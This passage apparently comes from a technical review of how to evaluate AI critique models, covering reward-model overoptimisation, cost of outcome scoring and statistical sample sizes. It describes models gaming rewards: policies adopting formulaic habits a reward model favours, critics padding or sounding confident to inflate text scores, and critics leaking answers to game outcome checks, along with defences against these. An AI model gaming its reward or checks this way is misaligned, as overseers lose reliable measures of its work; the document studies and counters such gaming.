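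*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same curve for methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. It measures quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answer to a human one. Correcting for length did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse, so policies evidently exploit other features too.

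More preference data allows more optimisation, but the returns shrink quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive that the best achievable gain in the true score grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log *M*, *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and *K* is the KL divergence allowed. Each extra unit of divergence therefore calls for about 2.7 times as much data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log *M* by only 40%.

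In experiments where a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the true scores, this form explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak score for the smallest proxy. Growth in line with log *M* explained 99.0%, too close to tell the two apart, but growth in proportion to *M* explained only 57%, which rules it out. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers. They did not train policies, and training might produce new ways to exploit the proxy.

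### Penalties that change during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tried to catch exploits as they appeared. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's outputs with their rewards and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one penalty each time, and penalties that no longer apply drop off the list. A smaller judge model checks every output against the list, and the reward becomes

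*r* = *r*(reward model) − 0.5 × (number of penalties that apply)

They tested this on counselling replies and short stories, with a separate benchmark for each:

| | Reward model alone: best → final | With penalties: best → final |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 3.69 → 3.37 | 3.92 → 3.80 |
| Stories | 58.9 → 54.8 | 62.1 → 60.5 |

With the reward model alone, the reward kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. About 60% of the counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The penalties reduced the decline in benchmark scores but did not eliminate it.

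The same model, GLM 5.2, proposed the penalties and graded the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured the method. A different grader, Kimi K3, also scored the policy trained with penalties higher, by 4.06 to 3.54 at the end of training. The gain was by far the largest on the part of the benchmark that marks down repetitive and formulaic replies, the kind of fault that many of the penalties target, and smaller on clinical skill and ethics.

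An obvious alternative is to train the reward model on examples of the exploits. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs of good and exploitative replies to its training data, then trained a new policy. The reward model's accuracy hardly changed (78.5% before and 78.6% after), and the new policy learned mostly different exploits. Penalties that change during training can respond to new exploits, but only once those exploits are common enough to appear in a sample.

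### Are text scores any safer?

Text scores can also be gamed, often more easily. Wang and colleagues found that a critic can raise its similarity to a reference by padding or repeating itself. It can also score well with a judge by sounding thorough. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* lists wordy, confident answers among the typical results of gaming a reward model. None of this necessarily helps the reviser. An outcome score with a sound check at least requires the final work to be right, so a critic that games it by leaking its own correct answer has still produced something useful.

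A person reading the critique "The answer is 47" can see at once that it explains nothing, so a text score is a useful second measure even for a developer who cares only about outcomes. The worst case is an outcome score based on a judge's opinion of the revised text, because a reviser can game it with the same padding and confident tone that can inflate a text score.

### What each defence catches

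| Defence | What it catches | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Work fitted to the visible tests | Faults that neither set of tests covers, leaked answers |
| Unseen revisers | Wording that works with only one reviser | Leaked answers |
| Leakage penalty | Answers stated outright or in other words | Answers that were easy to guess, partial solutions |
| Reward for correct verdicts | Critics that approve or reject nearly everything | Right verdicts with poor explanations, leaked answers |
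| Human audits | Whatever a careful reader recognises, including new tricks | Rare cases, problems solved privately |
| Evolving penalties | Habits that spread through many outputs | Exploits that are still rare or that look harmless |

Leaked answers get past three of the six defences. If the critic knows the answer or can work it out, the developer therefore needs a leakage penalty or an audit in addition to hidden tests.

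Of the possible additions to outcome rewards, rewards for correct verdicts have the most direct experimental support. They helped with Critique-RL's overcautious and overaggressive critics, and WebLoop tested them again. WebLoop's verdict score adds the share of failed requirements that the critic marks as failed to the share of satisfied requirements that it marks as satisfied, then subtracts 1, so a critic that approves or rejects everything earns 0. Revisions guided by critics trained only on improvement scored 38.0 on WebRise and 34.6 on WebGen-Bench, compared with 40.5 and 33.2 for critics trained only on verdicts. Rewarding verdicts first and then both gave 41.5 and 38.9, while rewarding both from the start gave only 39.5 and 33.2. The order therefore seems to matter, though differences of a point or two could be chance.

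Human audits are the only defence in the table that doesn't require someone to anticipate the trick or a model to recognise it. They are slow, and small samples can miss rare problems. If 2% of critiques leak the answer, a random sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none of them. Auditors could improve their odds by starting with critiques that have high outcome scores but low text scores, since these are the most likely to be bare answers.

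## What outcome scoring costs

A judge can score the text of a critique by reading it once, or a program can compare it with a reference. Outcome scoring requires a reviser to rewrite the draft using the critique, and then something has to check the result. Measuring uplift also requires the reviser to rewrite the draft without the critique.

### Work per critique

Scoring *m* critics on one draft, with *k* revisions for each critique, takes *mk* revisions plus *k* more for a shared control, and each revision must be checked. Four critics with one revision each therefore take five revisions and five checks per draft, while scoring the text of their critiques takes four readings. Extra controls add to the total. Kim and colleagues compared four critics and also had the reviser work with no critique, a generic critique and a critique written for another draft, so three of every seven revisions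 were controls.

Writing critiques can take little time. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) describes a training method that adds critiques but no revisions. In each training step, the model wrote critiques of about 175 tokens each for 16 to 18 of the 128 solutions, which took 6% of the step's time.

Estimates of how much time revisions add to training vary widely, even for the same method. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) trains a model on its revised answers as well as its first ones, and reports that this took 2% more computing time than ordinary training for one model and 6.5% more for another. *R³L* (2026) measured 2,318 seconds per step for the same method in its slowest setting, against 1,148 without critiques. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation*, the version with critiques was slightly faster, at 820 seconds against 890.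 The three comparisons used different models and hardware. They may also differ in whether revisions were added to the first attempts, as in *R³L*, or replaced some of them.

Text scores also take time when used as training rewards. When Wang and colleagues trained a 7B reward model, comparing critiques with human ones raised the time per step from 156 to 289 seconds, or to 196 seconds when the scoring ran alongside other work.

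### Fixed costs

Mathematics problems often come with an answer key, but scoring code reviews by outcome requires a working copy of each project and tests to run on it. For c-CRAB, Zhang and colleagues built software environments for 410 pull requests, of which only 184 reached the final benchmark. For some older projects, a coding agent first had to work out which versions of other software the code needed. Writing the tests and running the trial repairs took further work.

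Scoring a new review tool takes only 184 revisions, because the agent revises each pull request once, using all the comments on it. A separate revision for each of Claude Code's 1,336 comments would have taken about seven times as many revisions. But a single revision can't show which comments helped.

Scoring reward models by outcome requires training a separate policy for each one, which takes more resources than any other step. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore limited their experiment in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* to nine reward models. They generated 128,000 answers for the reward models to score, trained nine policies and collected 12,190 human votes over six days. Even then, the best policy's lead over the second was within the margin of error.

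In *R2-Write* (2026), training a writing model with reinforcement learning took 580 A100 chip-hours, and scoring its work with a judge model cost $1.90 on one benchmark and $2.70 on another. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the training cost about $1,160, more than 400 times as much as either evaluation.

### How many drafts a comparison takes

Suppose one critic has a fix rate of 30% and another has 33%. An evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. If each critic gets its own random sample of wrong drafts, the number of drafts per critic is

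*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.33 × 0.67) / 0.03² ≈ 3,750

The two numbers in the first bracket come from the normal distribution and stand for the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The comparison needs 7,500 revisions in total, not counting any controls.

If both critics work on the same drafts, differences in difficulty largely cancel out. What matters then is *d*, the share of drafts that get fixed with one critic but not with the other:

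*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*d* − 0.03²) / 0.03²

If *d* is 10%, the evaluator needs about 860 shared drafts, or 1,720 revisions. In that case, only the better critic would succeed on 6.5% of the drafts, and only the other critic would succeed on 3.5%.

A *d* of 10% may be optimistic, because a reviser can succeed with a critique once and fail with the same critique the next time. If the two critics' results were unrelated, they would differ on about 43% of drafts, and sharing drafts would save nothing. All these figures count only wrong drafts, and measuring break rates takes right drafts as well.

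Repeating each attempt reduces the noise from the reviser. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the trade-off, which becomes, for critics A and B,

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/*K* + σ_B²/*K*) / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect and *K* is the number of attempts per draft, each with a new critique and a new revision. The variance ω² measures how much the gap between the critics' true success rates changes from draft to draft, and σ² measures how much a critic's result on one draft changes from attempt to attempt. With Miller's illustrative values of 1/9 for ω² and 1/6 for each σ², detecting a difference of three points takes roughly:

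| Attempts per draft | Drafts | Revisions per critic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,900 | 3,900 |
| 2 | 2,400 | 4,800 |
| 4 | 1,700 | 6,800 |
| 8 | 1,300 | 10,700 |

Repetition therefore makes sense when few drafts can be checked reliably, as in code review. When an answer key already covers thousands of problems, the same computation is better used on new drafts.

c-CRAB has only 234 tests. A score near 25% has a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 234), or about 2.8 points, so its 95% interval runs from 19.5% to 30.5%. Devin (24.8%), PR-Agent (23.1%) and Codex (20.1%) all fall inside it, and their order means little.

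Claude Code's lead over Devin is better supported. Together, the four tools passed 97 different tests and Claude Code passed 75, so Devin passed at most 22 that Claude Code failed. Since Claude Code passed 17 more tests overall, it passed at most 39 that Devin failed. The lead is therefore at least 17/√(22 + 39), or about 2.2 standard errors. That is just statistically significant for a single comparison, but not after a standard correction for comparing four tools with one another. The uncertainty is also somewhat larger than this calculation assumes, because some tests share a pull request and therefore a revision.

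Small gaps are a problem on other leaderboards too. *PolyRoute* (2026), a language benchmark with 322 test items, can distinguish its top five fine-tuned systems only if they differ by at least 3.6 points, but the largest gap between them is 2.8. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed nine models' scores on MMLU, a much larger test, and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant.

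### Sharing, skipping and screening

The easiest way to reduce the work is to give every critic the same drafts and the same reviser. This requires fewer drafts and lets the critics share one control. In their ECHO experiment, Li and colleagues gave the control as many attempts as the critic, which doubles the work of testing one critic but would add only a tenth to the work of testing ten. However, the resulting ranking may hold only for that reviser, since Kim and colleagues found that critics trained with one reviser were less useful to another. Repeating a small part of the test with a second reviser would help detect this.

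Revising only wrong drafts also saves time. The *R³L* method starts with half as many attempts and retries only those that fail, which cut the time per step to 774 seconds, less than ordinary training took. An evaluation can likewise revise fewer correct drafts, but it needs some of them to measure the break rate.

A developer with many critics to compare can screen them by text score and run the outcome test only on the top scorers. Testing 20 critics on 860 drafts takes 17,200 revisions, and testing five takes 4,300. But the screen may eliminate the critic that would have done best on the outcome test. If text scores and outcomes follow normal distributions and correlate at 0.5 across critics, that critic is among the top five on text score only about 60% of the time. Keeping ten critics raises that to about 85% but doubles the number of revisions.

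### Correcting a text score with a sample of outcomes

A text score can also make a small outcome test more precise. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply a statistical method called prediction-powered inference to comparisons of translation systems. For two critics, let *X* be the difference between their text scores on a draft and *Y* the difference between their outcome scores. The evaluator computes *X* for many drafts but *Y* for only a random few, and estimates the true difference as

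λ × (average *X* on the other drafts) + (average of *Y* − λ*X* on the few)

The second term corrects the first. If the judge favours one critic's style, that bias appears in *X* on both sets of drafts and cancels out on average. The number λ is the weight on the text score, and the evaluator estimates its best value from the data.

When *X* is available for far more drafts than *Y*, the share of outcome tests saved is about ρ², where ρ is the correlation between *X* and *Y*. A correlation of 0.5 saves a quarter of the tests, reducing 860 drafts to about 645, while a correlation of 0.3 saves only 9%. Judges may often be closer to 0.3. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences in 68% of 39,716 comparisons of AI answers. If each side wins half the time, the correlation is about 0.37, which saves about 13% of the tests.

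Correcting the metric with human scores matters more than the saving. When Gao and colleagues relied on one model-based metric alone, its 95% intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Adding a sample of human scores brought coverage back to nearly 95%. These results come only from machine translation, and the usual significance test can give too many false positives when the sample is small. The developer still needs a working outcome test, so the method doesn't reduce the fixed costs.

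Some pairs of critics need more outcome tests than others. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to cases where earlier results determine which models to compare next. A developer could use this to run more tests on critics that are hard to tell apart.

To run fewer outcome tests, a developer can calibrate the text score once and then use it alone, in line with Belz's proposal. Suppose outcome tests show that critiques graded 8 or higher have a fix rate of 40% and the rest have 30%. A critic with 70% of its critiques in the higher group would have a predicted fix rate of 37%. The prediction can fail when the reviser changes or when a critic learns to get higher grades without fixing more drafts, so the developer has to repeat the outcome test periodically. A recheck on 100 wrong drafts has a standard error of about five points,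 which is precise enough to detect a large drop in the fix rate but not a gradual decline.

### Verdicts before revisions

When Tang and colleagues trained RefCritic, they delayed the compute-heavy revision reward until the last 300 of 900 steps. For the first 600, they rewarded the critic only for correct verdicts and didn't run the reviser. Each step produced eight critiques for each of 128 drafts, so revising eight times per critique would take 8,192 revisions per step. Only critiques that correctly reject a draft can earn the revision reward, so a developer could skip revisions for the others. With or without skipping those, waiting until step 600 avoids about two-thirds of the revisions.

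The postponement didn't seem to hurt the critic. When the critic trained with both rewards from the start, accuracy after revision was 19.5% on AIME 2025 and 54.3% on OlympiadBench, 1.7 and 1.4 points lower than when verdicts came first. The run with both rewards from the start was probably shorter, so the order may not explain the difference. More verdict training did about as well as that run and required no revisions.

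*Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to criticise each step of its own solution and rewards the critique if its verdict on the final answer is correct. This training raised the share of wrong answers that the model caught from 11% to 43%, but lowered the share of right answers that it accepted from 99% to 90%. Rewarding verdicts takes little compute because it requires no revisions, but it gives no credit for advice that a reviser can use.

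### Work without an affordable outcome

To find out whether a critique improved a research proposal, someone would have to carry out both the original and the revised project, and luck could still decide which succeeded. Some harms, such as a gradual loss of skill among people who rely on AI advice, may take years to appear and have many other possible causes. In such cases, evaluators usually use expert ratings, checklists or judge models.

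These methods can at least assess the revised work instead of the critique. For research reports, Kim and colleagues used a benchmark that measures what share of a reference's key points a report supports and what share it contradicts. Training the critic and reviser together raised the share supported from 71.9% to 76.1% and lowered the share contradicted from 1.15% to 1.03%, but nobody tested whether the reports led readers to better decisions. For creative writing, the team also collected 450 human judgements, three for each of 150 pairs of texts, which were enough only because the preferences were lopsided.

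Another substitute is to give a critic a past proposal that failed for a known reason and check whether the critique identifies that reason, much as CR-Bench uses bugs that developers discovered later. This avoids the wait, but the model's training data may describe the failure. Even if the critic finds the flaw, nobody knows whether the revised project would have succeeded.
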